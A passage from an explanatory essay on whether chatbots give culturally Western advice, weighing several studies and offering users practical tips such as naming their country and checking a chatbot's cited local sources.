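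This is a good example of a model not using knowledge it has, and a fluent reply could easily hide the problem. The example is weaker evidence of a fixed worldview. If naming Indonesia or describing the family's expectations were enough to change the advice, the Western frame would be a default that users can override. Jeripity Venkata's results suggest that it is, since advice became less individualist when the question named the user's country. Piper's results give Barkin more support, because the models mostly gave the same liberal, secular advice in every language.

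Barkin also cites research showing that models do much of their reasoning in English, but a model can reason in English about Japanese norms. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an experiment in which a model trained on Japanese moral norms in English did better than one trained on Western norms in Japanese. This result suggests that the content of the training data matters more than its language.

A fairer test would have Indonesians compare a chatbot's advice with advice from Indonesian counsellors, without knowing which was which. If they found both equally suited to their families, that would count strongly against Barkin's view. The participants should vary in age, region and religion, because Indonesians don't all want the same advice about their relatives.

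### What a user can do

The best-supported step is to state the country and any other detail that changes the answer, such as a branch of Islam or the law a couple married under. A user who doesn't know which details matter can ask, "Does the answer depend on where I live?" Su and Cardie's results suggest this should often work, because models recognise many ambiguous questions when asked to check.

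Describing a culture's customs in the prompt, as well as naming the culture, may help with writing and translation. In *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, Abidi (2025) compared three prompts asking models to translate work emails from English into Japanese: a plain request, one that gave the recipient's cultural background, and one that explained Japanese norms of communication. Abidi found that prompts tailored to the culture can improve the translations' cultural fit.

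A confident tone is no reason to trust an answer about a little-known custom. In Chen and colleagues' test, most models were right only 20 to 50% of the time when they rated their confidence above 90%. Asking again in a new conversation is a better check, because an answer that changes is probably a guess. A consistent answer is less informative, since a model can repeat the same wrong default every time.

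If models have little reliable information about a place or faith, it is worth asking the chatbot to search for local sources and then opening the page it used. A Shia user in London who wants to know when the fast ends should check that the timetable comes from a Shia mosque there.
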